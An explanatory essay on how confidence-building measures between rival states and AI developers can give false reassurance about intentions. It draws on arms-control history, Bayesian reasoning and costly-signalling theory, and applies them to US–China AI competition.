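# When confidence building between rivals gives false reassurance about AI intentions

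## What are confidence-building measures, and what is false reassurance?

A confidence-building measure is a step that a government takes, alone or by agreement, to make a rival less afraid of it or less likely to misread its actions. Examples include a direct telephone line between two capitals and a promise to announce large military exercises weeks ahead. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) keeps a catalogue of measures for governments to consider, *Military confidence building measures*, which includes exchanging students between war colleges and covering the barrels of ships' guns.

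European armies invited foreign officers to watch their exercises before the First World War, according to Darilek in *East–West Confidence-Building*, but the term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomacy only with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that act, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to tell each other about major military activities. Diplomats have since extended the idea to outer space, cyberspace and AI. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, found that governments with very different positions on autonomous weapons all supported such measures, though they had hardly discussed what the measures would contain.

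Confidence-building measures are appealing partly because they are easier to negotiate than treaties that cut weapons. A measure that calms a groundless fear helps both sides, but the danger is that the same measure can also calm a justified one.

### The main kinds

Communication lines let leaders or commanders ask each other what is going on. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Krepon notes in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking* that Indian and Pakistani sector commanders have also had lines along the boundary that divides Kashmir.

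Advance notice of military activity lets neighbours know what to expect. In the Helsinki Final Act, governments agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, so that nobody would mistake a training exercise for the start of an invasion.

Observation and inspection let the other side look for itself. Pakistan allowed foreign defence attachés to watch a large exercise in 1989, and during the Kashmir crisis of 1990 both India and Pakistan let American observers monitor their deployments. Inspection goes further because the visitor can demand it. The 1986 Stockholm rules gave European states that right. After 1945 the four powers that occupied Germany exchanged military liaison missions, ostensibly to improve relations, but Darilek records that all of them soon used the missions to gather intelligence.

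Limits on activity restrict what armed forces may do. The Vienna Document of 1990 barred its signatories from holding more than one exercise of over 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any two years. Governments dislike such limits. Darilek observes that in the European talks, officials chose to reduce their armies rather than accept restrictions on how they could use them.

A declaration of intent is a statement of what a government will or will not do, or of what it believes. For example, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Krepon judged that the declaration left both sides' targeting plans unchanged but still mattered a great deal, because the strategists who theorised about fighting a nuclear war began to lose their standing.

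Arms control in the usual sense limits capability, for instance by capping the number of tanks each side may own, while confidence-building measures govern what rivals tell each other, what they let each other see, and how they use the forces they already have. Darilek stresses that the Helsinki measures did not aim to limit or reduce anyone's forces and came with no means of checking compliance. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), the framing paper for her later study, applies the same point to AI, noting that such measures do not address the causes of a conflict and need not limit a country's development of the technology. The distinction is a little blurred, since Darilek counts the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a kind of constraint measure. Still, a state can keep all its promises about hotlines, notices and visits while continuing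 a buildup.

### Preventing accidents and revealing intentions

A confidence-building measure can serve two different purposes. It can prevent accidents and misunderstandings, as when a phone call establishes that a missile went astray because of a malfunction. It can also reveal what a rival intends, as when inspectors find no sign of preparations for an attack.

Krepon draws roughly this line. He would call the early steps, such as hotlines and notice of exercises, "conflict avoidance measures", and he keeps "confidence-building" for a harder stage at which governments spend political capital on reconciliation. The board that advises the UN Secretary-General on disarmament used a similar division, recorded in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), but with the labels nearly reversed. In its version, measures that build "confidence" can work between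 parties that distrust each other, while those that build "trust" need sustained political investment. Readers can easily confuse the two uses, so it is safer to talk about preventing accidents and revealing intentions.

A government can learn almost nothing about its rival's intentions from success at preventing accidents. Suppose a state plans to seize a neighbour's province in three years, once its new missiles are ready. Until then, it wants to avoid an accidental war, which it would have to fight without them. So it answers the hotline promptly, gives notice of its exercises and keeps its warships at a safe distance. A state with no plans to attack anyone would do the same, so someone who looks only at the record of answered calls and avoided collisions cannot tell them apart. The record is evidence that the rival doesn't want a war this month, but not that it has no plans to start one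 later.

Krepon, a firm supporter of these measures, accepts the premises of this argument. He writes that prudent leaders will want to avoid accidental war however serious their grievances, and that the parties to an early measure need not share a motive so long as each sees some value in it. Governments can use the time they gain, he adds, to make peace or to prepare for the next war. India and Pakistan in the 1990s are an example. By his account, civilian and military leaders in both countries valued the measures that kept incidents from spreading, but violence in Kashmir went on. Pakistan also put off an agreement to exchange military bands and hold joint mountaineering expeditions and sailing races, which its officials had come to regard as cosmetic and politically damaging.

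Critics of the Helsinki measures warned that a state could give notice of an exercise, and even invite observers, as a prelude to a surprise attack. The notice would make its neighbour less anxious just when it had reason to worry. Darilek grants that the early measures offered no solution to this problem of false confidence.

Krepon argues that the process corrects itself, because governments will not take further steps if the first ones prove worthless. This seems too optimistic. A hotline that has prevented two border clashes has been useful, and a government may well go on to more trusting arrangements because of it. But the hotline's success showed that neither side wanted a clash, which is not what the more trusting arrangements depend on.

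### What makes reassurance false

The sender is the party that gives reassurance, and the receiver is the party that has to judge it. False reassurance occurs when the receiver becomes more confident in the sender's restraint than the evidence warrants, and relaxes its precautions as a result.

The owner of the imaginary province would be falsely reassured if, after five years of punctual notice of every exercise, it concluded that the neighbour had given up its claim and so moved two divisions away from the border. If it drew the same conclusion but left the divisions where they were, its opinion would be badly supported, but it would be no less safe. If it moved the divisions to save money while still suspecting the neighbour, it would be knowingly taking a risk.

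Whether reassurance is false depends on the evidence the receiver had, not on the outcome. Suppose a neighbour really had given up its claim to a territory and never invaded. The territory's owner still made a mistake if it moved its troops because of notices that a patient aggressor would also have sent.

An honest promise that the sender later abandons resembles false reassurance but is different. Puscas lists deception and a change of course after a change in domestic politics as separate common problems with confidence-building measures. A leader may mean a promise, and the receiver may have good reason to believe it, but then an election or a coup puts someone else in charge. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) call this the type shift problem. A country's "type", meaning its underlying willingness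 to exploit an advantage, can change with its personnel or circumstances. The receiver's judgment was correct when it was made. The receiver is falsely reassured only if it treated the promise as permanent from the start, or keeps relying on it after the new leaders have shown what they are like.

The other is a buildup that both sides knew about. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near the Polish border, in what Darilek calls an obvious attempt to intimidate Polish reformers. The Helsinki measures were already in place, and they did not stop Moscow. But intimidation works only if its targets notice it, and the exercises did not lull the Poles. The measures failed to restrain a rival, which is a different failure from leading the other side to stop watching.

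### The opposite error and the security dilemma

A government could avoid false reassurance by never trusting its rivals, but it would then be prone to the opposite error, misplaced suspicion, which means treating a sincere rival as hostile.

The security dilemma, which Robert Jervis developed in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, is the standard account of how states that want only safety can end up threatening each other. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each arms for its own protection. The weapons that protect one state can also threaten its neighbour. The neighbour arms in reply, the first state takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up less safe. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) adds that even certainty about a rival's present goodwill would not stop this cycle, because the rival may become aggressive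 later. Once the cycle is under way, each side tends to suspect that friendly gestures are meant to make it lower its guard. That suspicion is sometimes right, and Jervis warns that conciliation endangers a state if its rival is in fact aggressive.

A rival's actions seldom reveal its intentions, since fear and ambition can produce the same hostile act. Jervis gives the example of North Korea's attack in 1950, which Western leaders read as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand the communist world. It now seems that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced that the Americans would not resist. Reassurance also cannot relieve every fear. If two states each feel safe only with the larger army, no gesture can satisfy both.

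Suspicion also weakens deterrence. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only when it comes with the assurance "And if you stop, I won't". A rival that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to stop.

How to balance the two errors depends partly on the stakes. Jervis argued in 1978 that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain. A government can risk trusting somewhat too readily if betrayal would only be a nuisance, but it should lower its guard much less on the same evidence if betrayal would be fatal.

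### Who the rivals are in AI

The rivals in AI are states, above all the United States and China, and companies competing to build the strongest models. The US and Chinese governments now hold talks on AI. A government reassured by a rival might cut back precautions such as intelligence gathering or cyber defences, while a company might slow its own work because a competitor has promised to slow down too.

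The stakes could be very high, and if they only appear to be, that matters nearly as much. Some writers think a country would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lasting ability to get its way across every form of power, if it alone had AI far more capable than people. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but they worry that a government that thought it was possible might attack first to stop a rival from gaining that advantage.

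Private companies, not ministries, are building most of this capability in the United States, but Patell and Guest give several reasons why that gives a foreign government little reassurance. Washington can buy what the companies make, and the Pentagon has signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million. The government's ties to the companies may also grow closer. Finally, rivals may believe in close ties that do not exist. When Google's subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently connected the firm's abilities with American state power.

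The same concern surfaced in 2026 over particular products. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private Chinese fear of a closed American model that China could not use. In September, an article on the dangers of AI by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Beijing nonetheless rejected American calls to slow AI development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A government caught in a security dilemma could be expected to show alarm at a rival's systems while refusing to slow its own, but an ambitious government would act the same way.

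A company's capability is also hard to see from outside because developers can deploy systems internally, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One described how a company might train a powerful model, never release it, and sell cheaper models that learned from it. Twenty people are a small sample, but if a company did this, rivals would be judging it by its weaker products. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that even domestic policymakers can't see enough to measure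 the risks of such models, and proposes that companies report what the models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and oversight apply.

Confidence-building measures have mostly dealt with armies, which are large, belong to governments and move in the open. The UN's advisory board acknowledged in 2026 that states designed most existing measures for use with one another, and called for better ways of building trust between states and private companies. Its full recommendations are due in June 2027.

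## Why should a rival's reassurance change your mind, and by how much?

Governments can rarely see what a rival's AI systems can do, or how it plans to use them, so they judge by what the rival says and does. A reassuring act is evidence of restraint only if a restrained rival was more likely to perform it than a rival with something to hide. The larger that difference, the more a government should change its mind.

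### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose two governments have agreed not to build AI systems for a certain kind of cyberattack. One of them, the receiver, wants to know whether the other, the sender, is complying or secretly carrying on. It starts out 60% confident that the sender is complying. (All the figures in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real country.)

The sender's foreign ministry announces that it is honouring the agreement. Before the announcement, the receiver was 60% confident that the sender was complying. The receiver estimates that 95% of complying governments would make this announcement, as would 90% of concealing governments. Out of 1,000 such governments, 600 would be complying and 400 concealing. The announcement would come from 570 of the compliers and 360 of the concealers, so about 61% of the governments that make it would be complying.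 The receiver should therefore become about one percentage point more confident.

Now suppose that the receiver, again starting from 60%, asks to send inspectors to the sender's data centres. It estimates that 60% of compliers would agree, since some honest governments would refuse in order to protect other secrets, but that only 10% of concealers would. Of 1,000 possible senders, 360 compliers and 40 concealers would agree, so a sender that agrees is 90% likely to be complying. The other 240 compliers and 360 concealers would refuse, so a refusal lowers the receiver's confidence to 40%.

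These sums are an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It is simplest when the belief is written as odds, so that 60% becomes 60 to 40, or 1.5:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the sender is sincere, divided by its probability if the sender is not. For the announcement it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which hardly changes the odds. For accepting the inspection it is 0.60 / 0.10, or 6, which raises the odds that the sender is sincere from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 90%.

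Asking for an inspection can reassure the receiver only because a refusal would lower its confidence. The receiver should expect an acceptance 40% of the time, which would raise its confidence that the sender is complying to 90%, and a refusal 60% of the time, which would lower it to 40%. The weighted average is the 60% it started with. If the receiver would be reassured by any reply, the request doesn't test anything. By the same reasoning, the routine announcement has some use, because its absence would be noticeable. If only 5% of compliers and 10% of concealers would stay silent, silence should lower the receiver's confidence from 60% to 43%.

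Political scientists call a statement like the announcement cheap talk, because an insincere sender loses nothing by making it. The inspection is a costly signal, an act that an insincere sender would find expensive or risky. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the act must hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. Inspectors might embarrass a government that is complying, but they could expose the whole project of a government that is concealing one.

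The receiver has to guess these percentages, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If the receiver thought concealers could easily hide their work from visitors, and that half of them would therefore say yes, acceptance would raise its confidence only to 64%. Whether inspectors could find a hidden AI project is a separate and difficult question. Doing the arithmetic is useful mainly because the receiver has to consider what a cheat would have done, which is easy to forget when a rival is being friendly.

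### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A sender can tie its hands, making it costly to break a promise later, or it can sink costs, taking on a cost now that it can never recover. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in both when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these two differences gives four possibilities, of which theorists had discussed only two.

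Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs. The sender must pay installment costs in the future whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. A sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. If it does go to war, the shelters save lives, which offsets some of their cost.

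Researchers have applied this scheme to AI at least twice. In 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used it to survey how governments and companies could make their intentions clear, in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Patell and Guest applied it more narrowly, to an American promise not to threaten rivals' survival with very powerful AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | If the sender keeps its promise | Example from Patell and Guest | Example from CSET |
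|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | It pays all the same | Resources spent now on making models obey their written rules | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | It pays all the same | Researchers' time committed to the same problem | Continuing accounts of how data centres use AI chips |
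| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost | AI chips kept abroad, which the host could seize | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

The vow of sovereignty is close to cheap talk on its own. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening it by writing the principle into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The government could then require a public process for changing the specification and an audit whenever somebody removed the guarantee. These measures would make the vow somewhat harder to break, but they wouldn't stop a determined president, and developers can't yet make models follow their specifications reliably.

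Spending on research into obedient models is weaker evidence. As Patell and Guest point out, developers and governments want models that follow instructions anyway, so the spending signals little unless it comes with a public promise of restraint. A government that hoped to dominate its rivals would have at least as much use for obedient AI as a peaceful government would.

In Patell and Guest's example of a reducible cost, the United States would keep chips in a country over which it had little control. American users could still run them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This improves on a cash deposit, which a patient government could wait to get back before acting. The chips would still have to be worth more than whatever the United States could gain by breaking its word, and a government strong enough to overrun a rival might be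 able to take them back as well. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this at present.

CSET's definition of a costly signal is too narrow to cover all the examples it lists. It covers statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it backed down, which describes tying hands but leaves out sunk costs, since a sender bears those regardless. Several of the examples also would not separate honest governments from deceptive ones, because a government with aggressive plans would want good testing facilities and interpretable models too. CSET is more persuasive on how signals can go wrong. Companies may count costs differently from governments, and a signal can have unintended costs, as when Washington promotes "democratic AI" and offends partners who do not share those values.

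Quek also ran experiments on how people judge the four kinds of cost. Tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These experiments measured what convinces people, which may differ from what should convince them.

### Why an ambitious state might pay more

A sacrifice can look impressive and still reveal nothing about the sender's aims. Patell and Guest show this with a simple game. Country A is about to acquire overwhelming AI, and country B has to decide whether to attack first. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B does not. Before B decides, A can send a signal.

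To illustrate the result with made-up numbers, suppose each side would lose 10 in a war now. An aggressive A would gain 50 by dominating B later, while a restrained A would gain nothing from it. Suppose also that B will attack unless A visibly burns money to reassure it. A restrained A would burn up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would burn up to 60, because it would avoid the war and keep its chance to dominate B. Any sacrifice too large for an aggressive A would therefore also be too large for a restrained one. Sunk costs carry no information in this game, and installment costs fail for the same reason.

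Tying hands, by contrast, can make B safe without revealing anything about A's character. Suppose A accepts a penalty of 55 that falls due only if it tries to dominate B. The aggressive A would accept the penalty too, to avoid the war, but would then leave B alone because domination would bring it a gain of 50 and a penalty of 55. A costly signal can thus reassure either by revealing what the sender wants or by changing the sender's incentives. In the second case, the receiver needs to check the penalty more than the sender's sincerity.

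The result for sunk costs assumes that the signal burdens both kinds of country equally. That is true of burning money but not of admitting inspectors, who threaten a country that is hiding something far more than one that is complying. The model is a good argument against being reassured by expense alone, but it leaves open the possibility of signals that mainly burden cheats.

Patell and Guest also discuss what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make the feared act impossible, such as building AI systems that would refuse to help anyone attack another country. Such a guarantee would be the most convincing reassurance if it could be done, but nobody knows how to make models refuse reliably. Even an AI system that only did general science could still contribute to new weapons. A rival would also have to be sure that no other, secret system existed.

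### Why reassurance is harder than threat

Scholars broadly agree that a state can convince others it is willing to fight. They agree much less about whether it can convince them it is harmless, and some think it effectively can't. Yoder argues that reassurance is possible but systematically harder than making a credible threat.

One reason a rival's reassurance can be weak evidence is that rising states gain by posing as friendly. A weak state that showed hostile aims would provoke stronger countries to hold it back, so even a hostile state has good reason to cooperate until it has grown. The likelihood ratio of its good behaviour is therefore close to 1. Threats do not have this problem, because a rising state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the American-led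 order, but American observers knew that a China with such ambitions would also have cooperated, because cooperation let its economy grow without much opposition. The United States hedged, competing with China while continuing to deal with it.

Patell and Guest's power shift problem is an extreme form of the same difficulty. A government's restraint before it has powerful AI may be a poor guide to its conduct afterwards, when other countries can no longer do much to constrain it. The penalties it accepted earlier may also deter it less. If AI made a country many times richer, it might be willing to forfeit a deposit that seemed enormous when it was made. Patell and Guest speculate that a country could instead deposit things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

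Yoder warns against overstating this barrier. Formal models suggest that even when power is shifting, signals can stay informative enough to prevent an all-out preventive war between states with compatible aims, though costly hedging remains. The most ambitious states may not bother to reassure anyone, because they would rather take what they want at once. A rival's attempt to seem friendly is therefore some evidence that it is not one of these states, but it does little to rule out a patient opponent.

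Honest reassurance is also risky for the state that offers it. A state that means its threat loses nothing by committing itself in public, because it intends to follow through, and the weapons it buys to look determined will be useful if it has to fight. But to show that it is peaceful, a state has to cut its forces, pass up easy gains, or accept an arms agreement that favours the other side. Each of these leaves it more exposed, perhaps to a third country outside the exchange. Many honest states will therefore send only weak signals, which a dishonest state can easily copy.

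The inspection example shows how much information this removes. If fear of spies made honest governments so cautious that only 20% of them accepted inspectors, while 10% of concealers still did, an acceptance would raise the receiver's confidence from 60% to 75% instead of 90%. A refusal would lower it only to 57%, because most governments of both kinds would refuse.

Reassurance about AI can have a further drawback, which Patell and Guest illustrate with secret weapons programmes. If the Pentagon promised to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, rivals might infer that such weapons were coming.

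Yoder's remaining reason is that a receiver often cannot tell which issue motivates an act. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, national identity, military power or control over shipping. Washington would care a great deal about the last two and much less about the others. A state with threatening aims will say that its behaviour concerns something its rival doesn't mind. In a dispute over a specific possession, by contrast, each side wants its opponent to know what it most values, so that it can get concessions there.

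The ambiguity can also make a harmless state look dangerous. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several matters in the Western Hemisphere, which was much more important to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' remaining aims turned out to be largely compatible. A British official who had expected the quarrels to continue would have been too suspicious.

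A receiver can make reassurance more informative by changing the conditions under which the sender acts. Yoder mentions a policy of limited containment that applies whatever the sender does, which reduces what the sender gains by pretending to be friendly. Alternatively, the stronger state could withdraw from a region and see whether the rising state takes advantage. Withdrawal can produce very good evidence, but it puts the people who live in the region at risk, and they might reasonably object.

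### Do audiences punish a broken assurance?

Tying hands usually relies on audience costs, the penalty that voters or foreign governments impose on a leader who breaks a public commitment. Most research on audience costs concerns threats. If voters punished broken promises of restraint as severely as broken threats, a leader could make such a promise credible just by announcing it on television.

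Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, tested this on 2,226 respondents recruited online in summer 2014. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the American president threatened to send troops, and in others the president said the United States would stay out. The president then either sent troops or did not, and respondents said whether they approved.

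Among respondents who read that the president stayed out, 51% approved if the president had promised to and 29% if the president had threatened to intervene, a difference of 22 points. Among those who read that the president sent troops, 53% approved if this carried out a threat and 41% if it broke a promise to stay out, a difference of 12 points. So voters seemed to punish a broken promise of restraint, though about half as much as an empty threat.

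The president could escape even this smaller penalty by citing new information. When the president said new information had shown intervention to be in the national interest, approval for breaking the promise rose to 51%, statistically indistinguishable from approval for carrying out a threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear a promise to stay out as applying only for the time being. A leader who wanted to drop a promise about AI could easily find new information to cite, because the technology changes so quickly.

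Takei and Paolino then repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) that respondents again penalized a president for abandoning a threat, but not for breaking a promise to stay out. They concluded that the penalty might depend on the period or the context, or that researchers might have overstated the importance of consistency.

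Neither experiment closely matches the AI case. The president who broke the promise was helping a country under attack, which many voters would find easier to forgive than using AI against a rival that had relied on an American pledge, so the real penalty might be larger. But Yoder notes that publics tend to value a reputation for toughness, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A receiver would be unwise to rely much on the other side's voters to punish a broken promise.

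Foreign audiences could make a rival's reassurance more credible. Patell and Guest cite research by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro which found that a reputation for restraint makes later reassurance more credible, so a government might want to protect that reputation. Yoder adds that allies might punish a partner for breaking its word to another state, since they would question its promises to them. But this requires allies that object to the breach and have other partners to turn to. Allies with the same rival might welcome the breach. A state that had achieved dominance through AI would also have less reason to care what other states thought.

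Patell and Guest suggest using law to make the domestic consequences more serious, for instance by requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. A 2014 bill, which Congress never passed, defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. A strike by AI systems might last an afternoon and involve no soldiers, so it could fall outside a definition like that.

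### How quickly a good signal goes out of date

A rival's intentions can change after it signals them (the type shift problem), so even an accurate signal loses value with time. Patell and Guest give a reason to expect intentions to worsen as AI improves. Officials who have never held overwhelming power may want to use it once it comes within reach, and rivals may assume that they will.

The receiver in the example reached 90% confidence when the sender accepted its inspectors. Suppose that every year there is a 15% chance that a complying sender changes its aims and starts to conceal, perhaps because a new leader takes office, and that a sender who conceals never goes back to complying. With no further evidence, the receiver's confidence should fall to about 77% after one year, 65% after two and 55% after three. By then it is less certain about the sender than it was before the inspection.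 If it still behaves as though it were 90% sure, it is falsely reassured.

A new inspection would restore most of the lost confidence. If the rival accepts it, the same ratio of 6 raises the receiver's estimate from 55% to about 88%. Patell and Guest similarly argue for continuing diplomacy because it can renew old assurances and give some warning when aims shift.

How much decay a receiver can tolerate depends on what it stands to lose. In Patell and Guest's model, country B holds off from attacking only while the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive stays below B's losses from war divided by its losses from being dominated. If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 10%. If a restrained A has a 15% chance of turning aggressive each year, it would pass that limit in about eight months. The same calculation applies to milder precautions. B loses far less by keeping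 a team of intelligence analysts than by going to war, so a much smaller doubt is enough to justify the team, and B can keep watching a rival it mostly trusts without threatening anyone.

### Can cheap talk ever inform?

The argument so far may seem too hard on diplomats, since people often learn from statements that take no sacrifice to make. Where interests overlap, the speaker has no reason to lie. If two ships approach each other in a narrow channel and one captain announces a turn to starboard, the other should believe it, because neither gains from a collision.

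Yoder accepts that cheap talk can be credible, provided the receiver's reaction makes lying unattractive. In a model by the political scientist Robert Trager, for example, two states bargain over two issues at once and neither knows which one the other values more. A state that says it cares most about the first issue gives up its hope of concessions on the second, which makes the statement believable. Yoder's historical example is from the 1960s, when American readiness to concede over Czechoslovakia made it easier to believe that the United States would stand firm over Berlin.

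In talks about AI, a government that said it cared more about keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons than about restricting AI hacking tools could likewise weaken its bargaining position on hacking tools. Its rival could therefore take the ranking fairly seriously. But Trager's result applies to states that already know they are at odds over the issues being discussed. A government trying to appear harmless has a reason to misstate its priorities too.

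The objection fails for the statement that matters most here, "We have no hidden programme." This differs from the captain's announcement because a side that did have a hidden programme would also want its rival to believe the statement and relax. A shared interest in avoiding accidental war can make statements about accidents informative, but that interest does not extend to revealing whether one side is cheating.

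Sometimes rivals share an interest but one may still have a reason to lie. Suppose a government warns its rival that an AI agent has accidentally escaped from a laboratory and is now attacking the rival's computers. Both sides want to prevent a mistaken retaliation, but a government that had launched the attack on purpose would say the same thing. The rival should probably use the warning to protect its networks straight away, since it is useful for that even if the explanation is false, and keep an open mind about whether the attack was an accident.

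Patell and Guest treat talk as noisy evidence that still has some value. They think that if American officials kept stressing the same benign goals over many years, rivals could reasonably give a little more weight to benign interpretations. Long contact also gives inconsistencies in a false story more chances to show, and it builds the channels through which governments can negotiate signals that are harder to fake. But the value of a long series of meetings depends on whether each one could have gone differently, and people can easily overestimate that value.

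### Counting the same signal more than once

Suppose the receiver starts again at 60% confidence and sees three reassuring signs, each twice as likely from a complier as from a concealer. If the signs are independent, the receiver can double its odds three times, from 1.5 to 12, which raises its confidence to 92%. But if the signs are a speech by the foreign minister, an editorial in a state newspaper and a professor's friendly remarks at a conference, and one decision in the capital produced all three, they count as one signal. The receiver should then double its odds only once, which raises its confidence to 75%.

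These situations differ in whether a concealer that had already sent the first signal would find the second any harder to send. After approving the speech, it could easily arrange the editorial, but admitting inspectors would be harder. In real cases the signals often overlap in part, and the right answer then lies somewhere between 75% and 92%.

*Decoding Intentions* recommends compatible messages from public officials and company leaders as a way to make commitments on AI more credible. This works if the companies were free to contradict their government and had some reason to. Their messages add little if the government asked them to repeat its position, or if they share its interest in calming foreign rivals.

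Patell and Guest also rely on combining measures, expecting each to be inadequate alone but hoping that several together might be enough. But a presidential vow, a sovereignty clause in the government's rules for AI, and the appointment of officials with a record of restraint could all disappear after one election, so they count as roughly one measure against a change of aims. A law that obliges the president to consult Congress is closer to being a separate measure, because the president couldn't repeal it alone. Chips on foreign soil would be more separate still, since a new administration would have to get them back from somebody else.

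## When have such measures made crises less likely?

The confidence-building measures with the best record had modest aims. They kept warships from ramming each other and radar crews from mistaking a missile test for an attack, and some kept working even when relations were terrible. Most revealed little about either side's long-term plans, but they were still worthwhile because they reduced accidents.

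### Rules for rival navies

During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet that began to confront the US Navy in the Atlantic, Pacific and Mediterranean. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of the notices governments give before launching missiles, describes Soviet ships that disrupted American exercises, shouldered other vessels and shone lights at their bridges to blind the crews. American crews also misbehaved. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while making dangerously low passes over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*.

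According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington had proposed talks two months earlier, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The Soviet government seems to have feared that one of its own young, inexperienced officers would start a confrontation between the superpowers, according to a book review from Air University, a US Air Force college. Negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow later that month.

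Under the agreement, ships had to keep well clear of each other and could not hinder the other side's formations. They could still follow and watch a rival's vessels, but only from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, and they could not launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges. Pilots could not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics overhead. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the negotiators chose these general rules over fixed minimum distances and promised to discuss distances later. In 1973 the two governments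 also promised not to simulate attacks on non-military ships.

Officers from the two navies met every year to review how the agreement was working. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) says the agreement succeeded partly because naval officers ran it rather than career diplomats.

The reviews faced a hard test in 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the next review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then declare the agreement breached, and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went,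 but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

Three years later John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, told reporters that when the Soviets developed a new pattern of harassment, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. This is good evidence that the agreement itself affected behaviour, because each change followed a specific complaint.

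It is harder to say how far the number of incidents fell. Lehman said in 1985 that it was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and John Warner, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, later wrote that it had greatly reduced incidents. Both men had reason to think well of the agreement, and neither gave a count. Ling's doctoral thesis, *Confidence-building measures* (2012), was the first quantitative test of whether the agreement reduced dangerous incidents, forty years after it was signed.

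Counts of naval incidents before and after the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement are hard to compare. The agreement gave each navy a list of forbidden acts and a yearly occasion to complain about them, so officers probably reported more of what happened than before, which would hide part of a real fall. But the two governments also signed after a run of frightening incidents, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a calmer one even if nobody intervenes.

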